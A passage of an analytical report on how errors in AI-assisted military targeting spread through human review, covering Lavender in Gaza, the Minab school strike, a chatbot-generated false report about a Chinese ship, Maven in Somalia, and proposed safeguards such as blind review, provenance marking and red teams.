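The main objection to all this research is that a model playing a president does not show what a president would do after reading a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce how people use language models or how they should. An officer can ask a follow-up question, consult a colleague or ignore the answer. The Israeli personnel who were warier of AI when many civilians might die could well reject a recommendation for a nuclear strike.

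The models may also have treated the crises as fiction. Their training data included novels, strategy books and accounts of games as well as diplomatic history, and a scenario about a contest over oranium does not read much like an embassy cable. People can also be bolder in wargames than they would be in office, which is one reason to compare models with human players under the same rules, as Lamparth and colleagues did.

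The objection is weaker when a model influences a decision before anyone asks it for a recommendation. Suppose a model drafts five options for a commander and leaves out any concession, as Payne's results suggest it might. The commander can reject the most violent option and feel he has shown restraint, without noticing that none of the options let him back down. To test this, researchers would need to study the options models write themselves instead of the ones they pick from a list.

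A direct test of framing would give officers the same evidence about a crisis. Half would read a neutral description of the adversary and half a hostile one, and half of each group would have a language model to consult. Suppose that without the model, 20% recommend a strike after the neutral description and 40% after the hostile one. If the figures with the model are 22% and 60%, the gap has grown from 20 points to 38, so the model has amplified the effect of the framing. If they are 25% and 30%, the gap has shrunk to 5 points, so the model has reduced the effect.

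The researchers would also need some cases in which the hostile description is accurate. Otherwise, a model whose answers led officers to decide against every strike would appear to perform perfectly.

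## What happened in Gaza, at Minab and with the Chinese ship

Three cases have produced enough public information to follow an error from one stage to the next: Israel's use of a program called Lavender in Gaza, the American strike on the school at Minab, and a false report about a Chinese ship. The evidence is limited because armed forces keep most of their targeting records secret and, unlike in an experiment, nobody can give two groups of officers the same evidence and change only the advice.

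The quality of the evidence varies. Anyone can check satellite images of the school, but accounts of what officers saw and believed come mostly from anonymous sources. Many news outlets repeat the same original report, so their agreement does not make it more reliable.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

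According to these officers, staff first checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and judged about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. The officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target said he mainly checked that the target was a man. Abraham reported that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", although they knew about one name in ten was wrong.

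The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Neither side has published the sample, the lists or a record of how long reviews took.

If the officers are right, the check was poorly suited to the error, because a reviewer who did it perfectly would still approve every man whom Lavender had wrongly marked. Suppose Lavender lists 1,000 people, 100 of whom are not militants, and 10 of those 100 are women. If the reviewer removes all 10 women, 90 of the remaining 990 names are still wrong, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.1%.

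The officers also said that the number of names depended on how broadly their superiors defined a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition added police and civil defence workers. A sample checked under one definition could not show how accurate the lists would be under another.

The sample may have made later errors harder to catch, because its good result led commanders to drop the review that would have found them. But commanders reportedly knew about the 10% error rate and accepted it. That fits the explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer, in which senior leaders choose how much error to tolerate.

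One officer defended the program to Abraham, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Without Lavender, people who were distressed and short of time would have chosen the targets, and they might have made more mistakes. Nobody has published an error rate for targets that people chose alone during the same weeks, so his comparison remains untested.

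The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports the Israeli army's claim that such systems make its attacks more precise. It also quotes Abraham's view that AI let Israel achieve the results of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of an attack based on data. If he is right, the software mainly affected how people judged the whole campaign. A lower error rate would not answer that criticism, because an army could use a more accurate program to justify bombing many more places.

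### How the school at Minab stayed on the target list

Sources agree that the strike on 28 February 2026 killed well over 100 people, but their totals differ, partly because some count only children. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Hindustan Times gives Bloomberg's figure of 123 children and a UN fact-finding mission's figure of more than 150 people. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, cites Iranian authorities' reports of between 155 and more than 175 dead.

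In a non-binding report, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, and Bloomberg's sources said that some Pentagon staff knew this within hours. The full inquiry was still unpublished in late September, and the Pentagon reportedly planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections. Most of what the public knows about the decision therefore comes from officials who described the inquiry to reporters.

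| Stage | What reportedly happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Change of use | A wall, a separate entrance and a playground appeared years before the strike | Satellite images |
| Record | In 2019 an analyst noted the changes in a tool with no link to the main target database | Unnamed officials |
| Preparation | Staff had days to assess more than 1,000 targets | Unnamed officials; the military has announced the number of strikes |
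| Review | Analysts, lawyers and commanders remained confident that the site was military | Unnamed officials |
| Software | Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence | Unnamed officials; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| Civilian protection | Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team reviewed the site | Unnamed officials |

The evidence is strongest for the first stage. Livingstone cites Amnesty International, which found from satellite images that the wall separating the school from the Revolutionary Guard compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and used social media, and Albergotti reports that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

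The 2019 note shows that somebody caught the error. According to The Decoder, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, other people also reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times found that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, at least three years after the wall went up. Their age cannot fully explain the mistake, because an analyst had noticed the changes that same year.

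The New Indian Express says that confidence in the target's classification as military stayed high as the case passed from intelligence staff to imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The lawyer may have trusted the imagery specialist's verdict, or both may have read the same old record and separately reached the same conclusion. In either case, the failure to correct the record made later reviewers more likely to err. Hiding one reviewer's verdict from the next would have helped only in the first case, but a recent image could have helped in both.

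Livingstone also reports that Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If it drafted one for the school, the lawyer would have read an argument that assumed the site was military. No published account describes what any such draft contained or whether anyone relied on it.

### What Maven added at Minab

The main evidence that software made the error worse is the claim that staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence. If they did, they would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current.

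Hypothetical figures show how far this could mislead them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records describe a site that has since changed, and staff believe that Maven flags 80% of such records and never flags a good one. They would estimate the risk that a record without a warning is out of date at 4 in 984, or about 0.4%. If Maven does not check for changes at all, the true risk is 2%, about five times as high.

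Palantir's denial of responsibility for outdated data may be correct under its contract, but people may still rely on a check that nobody promised them. The officials described what staff expected, which does not prove that staff looked less carefully. Investigators could compare how many old images staff opened for targets in Maven with how many they opened for similar targets before using it.

Reports also disagree about the software's role in choosing targets. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources say the compound was probably on a list people had built over decades. Both could be right if the software ranked targets that people had already listed. Hudson, citing Reuters, writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed a target, or only that an officer viewed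 it on Maven's map. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target, and later that month Livingstone found that they had received no official explanation.

The view that old data and weak staffs caused the Minab strike has strong support. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. In 2015 US forces hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and in 2021 they misidentified a group of people and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The 2015 strike came two years before Project Maven began, so a military can make this kind of mistake without Maven.

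Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip the optional vetting of intelligence on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command requested that vetting.

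These facts explain why the staff was vulnerable to a bad record. Maven could also have contributed, since an overstretched staff has more reason to hope that software is doing the checking. In an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks.

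If he is right, and each person worked 40 hours a week, the planning work per target fell from at least 52 hours to 2.4 minutes, which would leave far less time for someone to notice a playground.

Supporters of AI can argue that better software would have saved the school. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last day or two before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare new and old images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did. So a useful tool may have been available, but reviewers would have used it only if they already suspected a problem.

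Distrust of machines explains little here. No published account describes an officer rejecting a correct warning from Maven.

### A report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, describes how the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the Iran war that spring. The military was relying on an intelligence report that, because of a chatbot's mistake, falsely claimed the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

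The episode began with information from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four people told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions.

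CNN could not determine what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official said the government's tools were mostly copies of commercial ones, so the distinction may matter less than it seems.

The retellings also differ on how the chatbot got its information. According to The Indian Express, the analyst gave it public information and classified signals intelligence. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account, says the chatbot combined public information with intercepts held in government databases. If the analyst chose the material, that choice may have influenced the answer, as in Moore's example of the suspicious house. If the chatbot found the material itself, the analyst may never have seen the passage it misread.

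The second use of AI probably made the error harder to catch. Știrile ProTV describes the standard report as the kind of document military officials trust. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. A reader of the original exchange would have known to check the chatbot's reasoning, but the finished report no longer showed that the reasoning came from a chatbot.

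A person could have caused the same problem by typing the chatbot's answer into the form. The cause was presenting an unchecked answer in a trusted format, which AI made quicker. This would have been harder to do if the form had required the analyst to say how a chatbot contributed to each claim.

This case also limits how much reassurance we can draw from the Israeli experiments on algorithm aversion. Participants in those experiments knew when information came from an AI system, and many became more cautious. Commanders who read the report on the ship apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so even those who were wary of AI had no reason to apply that caution to the report.

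Little is known about the check that stopped the operation. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", while the other accounts mention only officials. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says nobody has disclosed which checks, if any, the report passed before it reached the forces preparing to board. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot's answer was doubtful.

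If the military always re-examines intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, a planned safeguard worked, though late. But if someone just happened to become suspicious, the next false report might get through. Those who trust human control can fairly point out that people stopped the operation, but their case would be stronger if they could show that the check was routine and used evidence other than the chatbot's answer.

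Old data does not seem to explain this case, since no one has reported that the manifest was out of date. Haste may have contributed. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI had increased pressure on analysts to produce and share information quickly, and several sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools. If the officials are right, the software helped to create any haste, so haste and AI are not really separate explanations.

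One source said that similar false answers had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. Nobody has published how often this happens. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If they entered 30 million, and one in a million led to a serious false report, there would be 30 such reports. The real number could be far lower, because most of these prompts probably had nothing to do with intelligence and the analyst may have used a different tool.

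### Where the three cases support each view

The table compares the evidence for the four influences on a decision. Most entries rest on unnamed sources.

| | Gaza | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | About one name in ten reportedly wrong; Israel denies using AI this way | No published evidence that Maven mislabelled the school | The chatbot misidentified the cargo |
| Display | Little public information about what reviewers saw | Some staff expected a warning if intelligence was old | A standard report concealed the chatbot's part |
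| Group | Commanders reportedly accepted a very short review | Reviewers shared the same false confidence | Commanders acted on the report before anyone caught the error |
| Framing | A broader definition of an operative reportedly added police and civil defence workers | An order for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for review | The analyst's question is unknown |

The Chinese ship is the clearest example of an AI error that later steps made harder to correct. At Minab, an error in human records misled later reviewers, and it is still unclear whether Maven made them less careful. In Gaza, the officers describe a policy that let known errors through. Preventing all three would require improving the chatbot or the way analysts use it in the ship case, the database in the Minab case, and the commander's rules in Gaza.

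None of the cases shows the full cycle, in which a wrong answer changes the next question and that question leads to another wrong answer. Records of what staff asked for after each strike might show it. For Minab, for example, investigators could check whether the database recorded the strike as a successful hit on a military site, and whether anyone used that record to select similar targets.

The three cases also cannot show how often errors grow. Reporters investigated them because many people died or because a war seemed close. Like accident reports, public accounts leave out errors that people caught early. They also leave out wrong strikes that the military recorded as successes, so the cases could make AI-assisted decisions look either worse or better than they are.

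### Civilian deaths after Maven reached Somalia

Studying a larger set of strikes could avoid some of these problems. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examined American strikes in Somalia for The Intercept and Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties. According to *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the article, Maven's computer vision reached US special forces at Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017, a date taken from Katrina Manson's book on the project.

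Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

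Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If the death rate per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

The share of strikes that harmed civilians could also have risen by chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and slightly more than one in five of 153 is about 31 or 32. If the risk per strike had not changed and the strikes were independent, a gap at least this large would still appear in roughly one comparison out of four or five. The data are consistent with either an increase in the risk to civilians per strike or no change.

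Maven's supporters could reply that the programme was meant to increase the number of strikes. The software would then have contributed to the larger total even if each strike was as careful as before. Shabibi similarly notes that Project Maven aimed to find more targets and speed up strikes. But the US government also changed its policy in Somalia at around the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of the country as areas of active hostilities in March 2017, which lifted Obama administration rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

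Strikes increased before Maven arrived. Amnesty International found that they surged in April 2017, with 34 between Trump's declaration and the end of the year, according to an AFP report republished by SpaceWar. That is about 3.8 a month, compared with Airwars' average of 2.7 a month over the two years before Maven and 6.4 over the two years after. The two organisations may count strikes differently, but the timing suggests that policy had begun to drive up the number before the software could have.

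Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) describes a 2018 strike near El Buur that killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. A military review found that analysts felt pressure to strike quickly and disagreed about who was in the vehicle. The strike happened after Maven was introduced, but these human failures have no known connection to AI.

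Comparing civilian deaths before and after Maven's arrival could give the opposite result in Iraq and Syria. Maven reached the campaign there in the same month as it reached Somalia, soon after the battles for Mosul and Raqqa had ended. If civilian deaths then fell because the heaviest fighting was over, the comparison would make Maven appear to have saved lives.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that secrecy makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. The analysis cannot show that Maven caused the additional deaths, though readers might infer this from the headline. It does support the narrower claim that no public evidence shows Maven reduced civilian harm. Asked about this, Palantir said its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny reports no supporting figures from the company.

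### A correct detection and a disputed attack

Shabibi also describes a case where Maven reportedly detected something that people had missed. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away, and the ground commander called in an attack.

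A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged what it meant. An accuracy test would count the detection as a success. Forces in the middle of a dangerous raid had reason to see an approaching vehicle as a threat, and a box on a screen could draw their attention to it but not show who was inside. A better detector could lead to more mistakes of this kind if people treat everything it detects near a raid as hostile.

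According to public figures from 2024, Maven was 60% accurate and human analysts were 84% accurate. Manson's book reports that Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on drone footage from there.

"Detection accuracy" could also mean either the share of trucks that the software found or the share of its boxes that surrounded a truck. If it found only one truck in ten, analysts who relied on it would miss the other nine, which would mainly cause errors of omission. If only one box in ten surrounded a truck, analysts would have nine false detections to reject, which would mainly cause errors of commission. Both sets of figures predate the Iran war, so neither shows how accurate Maven was at Minab.

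Researchers could learn more by comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same country and under the same rules. They would need a record of what the software contributed to each strike. The Pentagon classifies the number of strikes that Maven assisted, but better access might not be enough. For *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars asked the US military about a civilian it had acknowledged killing in strikes in February 2024. A spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes.

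## Whether training, procedure and design can stop an error from spreading

If the US military can't say which strikes involved AI, it can't easily tell whether a safeguard has made those strikes more accurate. Most tests of such safeguards come from civilian laboratories, and official reviews mainly show whether the Pentagon carried out the measures it promised.

### Practice with a system that fails

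Training is meant to make people check outputs they would otherwise accept, but just telling them to check may not be enough. Telling the students in Skitka's flight simulator that they must verify each prompt made no significant difference.

Letting people experience a program's failures during training seems to help more. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with a program that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced rare program failures during training later checked more of the information behind its advice. The training reduced careless checking but may not eliminate it.

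Such training has to match the way the system fails. The Patriot crews had drilled for years, but nobody had taught them that the software could misclassify an aircraft as a missile. An analyst could prepare for a site like Depot 14 by studying pictures of cranes that the vision model had labelled as launchers. That lesson might soon go out of date, because the Pentagon wants to field new models within 30 days of their release, and the next version might label cranes correctly but mislabel fuel trucks.

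Some US forces have trained against bias in general. Joint Special Operations Command developed a course on cognitive bias and required it in mission rehearsals and before deployments, according to a May evaluation by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026). The watchdog wanted standard training for the other commands, partly because most had not carried out strikes recently. Its evaluation assessed whether commands had followed a plan and did not establish whether trained staff made fewer mistakes.

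Other proposals deal more directly with AI. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, called for specialised training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems, Military Times reported. *Bias Vs. Bots* proposes a course built around a fictional operation in which an adversary disrupts and distorts the information that reaches an officer. Researchers could test such a course by giving trained and untrained officers the same misleading reports and counting how many each group caught.

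Training takes time before a war but almost none at the moment of decision, so it suits a force that values speed. It helps less when an analyst has only a minute to check the model's output, even if the analyst knows exactly how the model fails.

### Answering for accuracy

People may check more carefully if they expect to be held accountable for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants showed less automation bias than people who were not accountable.

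Whom people answer to affects how critically they examine their own thinking. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants tend to shift their views towards it. If the analyst at Depot 14 knows that her colonel wants launchers destroyed, answering to him could make her less critical. A reviewer with no stake in the number of strikes would be a better audience.

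Someone also has to check afterwards who was right. At the September hearing, Steven Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and called for reviews after operations to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon also state in its annual civilian-casualty reports whether AI was involved, which the law does not specifically require.

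The Army was building a data platform with standard reports on civilian harm incidents, due for first use in October 2025, but stopped funding it. The Intercept (2026) reports that the inspector general's findings became public on the same day that the commander of the Iran war said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. It notes that the platform could have helped with such checks. Without such records, a superior can see how many nominations an analyst cleared today but not how many of them were wrong.

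Accountability also takes time. If the analyst spent 90 seconds writing a reason for each decision, her forty waiting nominations would take an extra hour.

### Seeing the evidence before the answer

Trained and accountable reviewers still see the software's label when they open an image. A stricter procedure hides the label, the rank and any earlier verdicts until the reviewer records her own judgement from the raw evidence. This extends cognitive forcing to a chain of people, so one reviewer's mistake cannot influence the next reviewer's first impression.

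Research in forensic science suggests that experts may need this protection. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but suggested that the prints came from a famous case of mistaken identification. Only one examiner still called the prints a match. The sample is too small to show how common such changes in judgment are.

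*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the order of human and AI judgements mattered when 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them take longer.

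The procedure therefore made people more independent, but that does not guarantee better decisions. A headquarters would need a rule for disagreements, such as sending them to a third analyst who has additional pictures. A second analyst who receives only the hazy image of Depot 14 and the six-year-old record may also confirm the launchers, even without knowing that anyone else did.

Reviewing every nomination this way would require many more analysts, so a staff might check a random sample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and separate analysts examine a sample of 100 and spot 80% of the errors in it. They should find about four. About 46 wrong nominations would remain on the list, but the commander would have reason to think there were dozens and could order a fuller review. The sample helps protect people only if he acts on it. In Gaza, according to the Israeli officers, a sample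 in which about one name in ten was wrong led the army to drop individual checks.

### Marking what a machine wrote

Commanders who read the false report about the Chinese ship apparently had no sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A label on AI-written passages would have given them one. Such labels may become more necessary. Tom's Hardware reported that Frank Whitworth, who led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026.

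A mark alone doesn't show readers which statements are wrong. The Israeli personnel who were wary of AI information in general might doubt accurate passages as well as false ones. In Kahn and colleagues' test, West Point cadets followed an algorithm's advice about as often as a human analyst's, so a mark might have little effect on officers like them.

Marking only some AI-written passages could make readers trust the unmarked ones more. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear, Collins and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false news headlines, and readers found the headlines without warnings more accurate than they otherwise would have. The same could happen if a headquarters marked text that came straight from a chatbot but missed chatbot text that an analyst had pasted into a form.

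Full provenance is more useful than a mark because it lets a reader see which claim is weak. Software could also use it to detect when several items rest on one source, as the box, rank and summary for Depot 14 did.

Records of where information came from should also show how certain it was. The word "probable" disappeared between the analyst's notes on Depot 14 and the database. Under a 2022 Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm, the Joint Staff was to standardise the terms for levels of certainty in operations and intelligence doctrine. The inspector general concluded that the Joint Staff's work might not fully meet the plan's intent, and the Joint Staff asked the inspector general to delete that conclusion.

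Software could record most of this without slowing the analyst. The reader would have more extra work than the analyst, because opening four sources for each of forty nominations means looking at 160 documents.

### Looking for evidence against the target

Andrew Moore's user asked an AI system to show that a house was hostile. He could also have asked what would show that it was an ordinary home. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that people judged evidence more impartially when told to consider how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. Telling people to be fair and unbiased helped less.

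Analysis of competing hypotheses, a formal procedure for intelligence analysts, is based on a similar idea. Analysts list several explanations and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested it in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* by randomly assigning 50 analysts to use the procedure or not. Those who had learned it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

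One search whose result would differ between a launcher garage and a civilian business is more useful than a long list of explanations. Suppose a staff is 90% sure that a shed holds launchers. Searching a business directory turns up a current tenant for 60% of civilian sheds and, because of errors or cover stories, for 2% of launcher garages. If the search finds a tenant, the odds that the shed holds launchers fall from 9:1 to 0.3:1, a probability of 23%. If it finds nothing, the probability rises to about 96%. Either result is more informative than thousands of items about parked pickups, and the search might take five minutes.

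A red team can carry out such searches for a whole staff. US doctrine defines a red team as a group that explores alternatives independently. The 2022 plan relied on red teams to help prevent mistaken target identification. The Army reopened its red-team school and held the first course in the autumn of 2023. Army officials later told the inspector general that they had stopped funding the instructors and all the Army's other civilian-harm work.

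The essay in War on the Rocks proposes giving part of this job to AI. A "live red team" would test every targeting recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria while the staff worked. The essay argues that commanders would welcome this, since a bad strike can end their careers and perhaps send them to prison. But it concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. An AI red team that had only the file on Depot 14 might also ask good questions about blast damage but still assume that the shed was a garage.

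### Tracing failures before anyone uses the software

Engineers can look for weak points between people and software while still designing a system. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) sets out a five-step method for this. Engineers draw the activities of the person and the machine in separate lanes of a diagram, then mark each place where one passes something to the other. They apply a general list of possible failures to each of these handovers and adapt the list to the system being designed. Finally, they trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

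Larwood and colleagues suggest six questions to ask when a machine gives information to a person. The table applies them to Depot 14, using invented findings.

| Question about the output | What engineers might find |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often is it acceptable? | The vision model does well on test images and worse on pictures of ports |
| Bias: do the errors follow a pattern? | Heavy civilian trucks often receive the label "launcher" |
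| Variability: does the same input give the same answer? | The drafted summary contains "confirm" in some runs and "suggest" in others |
| Stability: can a small change in the input alter the answer greatly? | Slight haze moves the site from fortieth place to fourth |
| Uncertainty: does the system take account of doubt and report it? | The display leaves out a close second label |
| Robustness: does it cope with unfamiliar cases? | The model has no label for truck-mounted cranes |

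Engineers also ask whether the user intends to use the output as the designer meant it to be used. In the paper's main example, an AI system at an invented airport recommends a landing order for aircraft. If the controller can't understand a recommendation in time, she may trust the system too little and start ignoring it, or trust it too much and follow it without understanding it. Tracing that difficulty backwards suggests it could come from unusual data or from a recommendation that changes with every small change in the input.

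The forward trace should show whether later stages enlarge or reduce an error. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that is green when a reading is above 50% and red when it is below. If the reading hovers around 50%, the light flickers. A later system that responds only to larger changes would remove the flicker, but one that is equally sensitive could make it worse. Similarly, a ranking program could hold Depot 14 in place until a second image supported the new label.

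This method is close to a test for compounding errors, but the paper concentrates on the middle steps and gives no fixed procedure for tracing failures. It also doesn't report a trial on a working system. Researchers could run one by asking some engineers to predict failures with the method and others to predict them without it, then watching a real staff to see whose predictions were better. The method leaves ordinary human-machine interface problems to other techniques, so engineers using it might miss a database that nobody updates, unless they trace a failure back that far.

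One of the paper's suggestions is to monitor operators after deployment for unusual patterns in what they accept. If an analyst accepts every label a model gives her for a week, the model may be excellent, or she may have stopped checking. Her superiors could find out which by occasionally giving her labels they know to be wrong, as long as they remove those cases before anyone can act on them.

All this work takes time before deployment. A force that fields new models within a month of their release would have to repeat at least part of it for each one.

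### When a second machine can help

AI may be most useful for checking records that people have neglected. The Decoder says AI is supposed to close gaps like those behind the Minab strike, where an analyst's note never reached the main target database. After the strike, Palantir reportedly built additional AI to double-check more of the targeting work. To judge these tools, outsiders would need to know what evidence the tools use, how many outdated records they find and whether a warning stops a target nomination.

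Feldstein told the September hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. This could save labour. Suppose 20 of 1,000 fixed sites have changed use since anyone last looked. A program compares old and new pictures of every site and flags 16 of those 20, along with 49 sites that have not changed. An analyst who spends 15 minutes on each of the 65 flagged sites needs about 16 hours, instead of 250 hours for all 1,000, but would not examine the four changed sites that the program missed.

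Now suppose the second program reads only the target database and the old pictures that people used to write its entries. The entries match the pictures, so the program approves all 20 changed sites, and the staff now has what looks like an extra confirmation for each. A more capable model might do no better, because nothing it receives shows the change.

The Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, according to Defense One. Using a single platform could put a note like the one from 2019 in front of the people choosing targets. But with fewer separate systems, a second check is more likely to rely on the same records as the first.

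### Rules, and the people to apply them

US rules require human judgement, but they mostly cover weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. An officer who orders an ordinary missile strike after reading Maven's list has formally exercised judgement, even if he knew little about the target.

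Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She wanted the military to test systems under realistic time pressure, and to check whether operators can interrupt them and whether investigators can trace their decisions afterwards. Chapa warned, though, that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. The War on the Rocks essay contrasts this with the mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, where a review could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed.

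A 2021 Pentagon memo also sets out six general principles for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and continuous monitoring. Officials treat them as important guidance but not as binding rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects were applying the principles. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had at least begun to do so. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

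The ten projects may not be typical of the 300, and some were still at an early stage. Six of the ten teams had identified risks in operational use, which could be a good sign, because a team usually has to look for risks to find them. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying. If nobody monitors a system in use, a model that was accurate in testing could become less accurate in a new region without anyone noticing.

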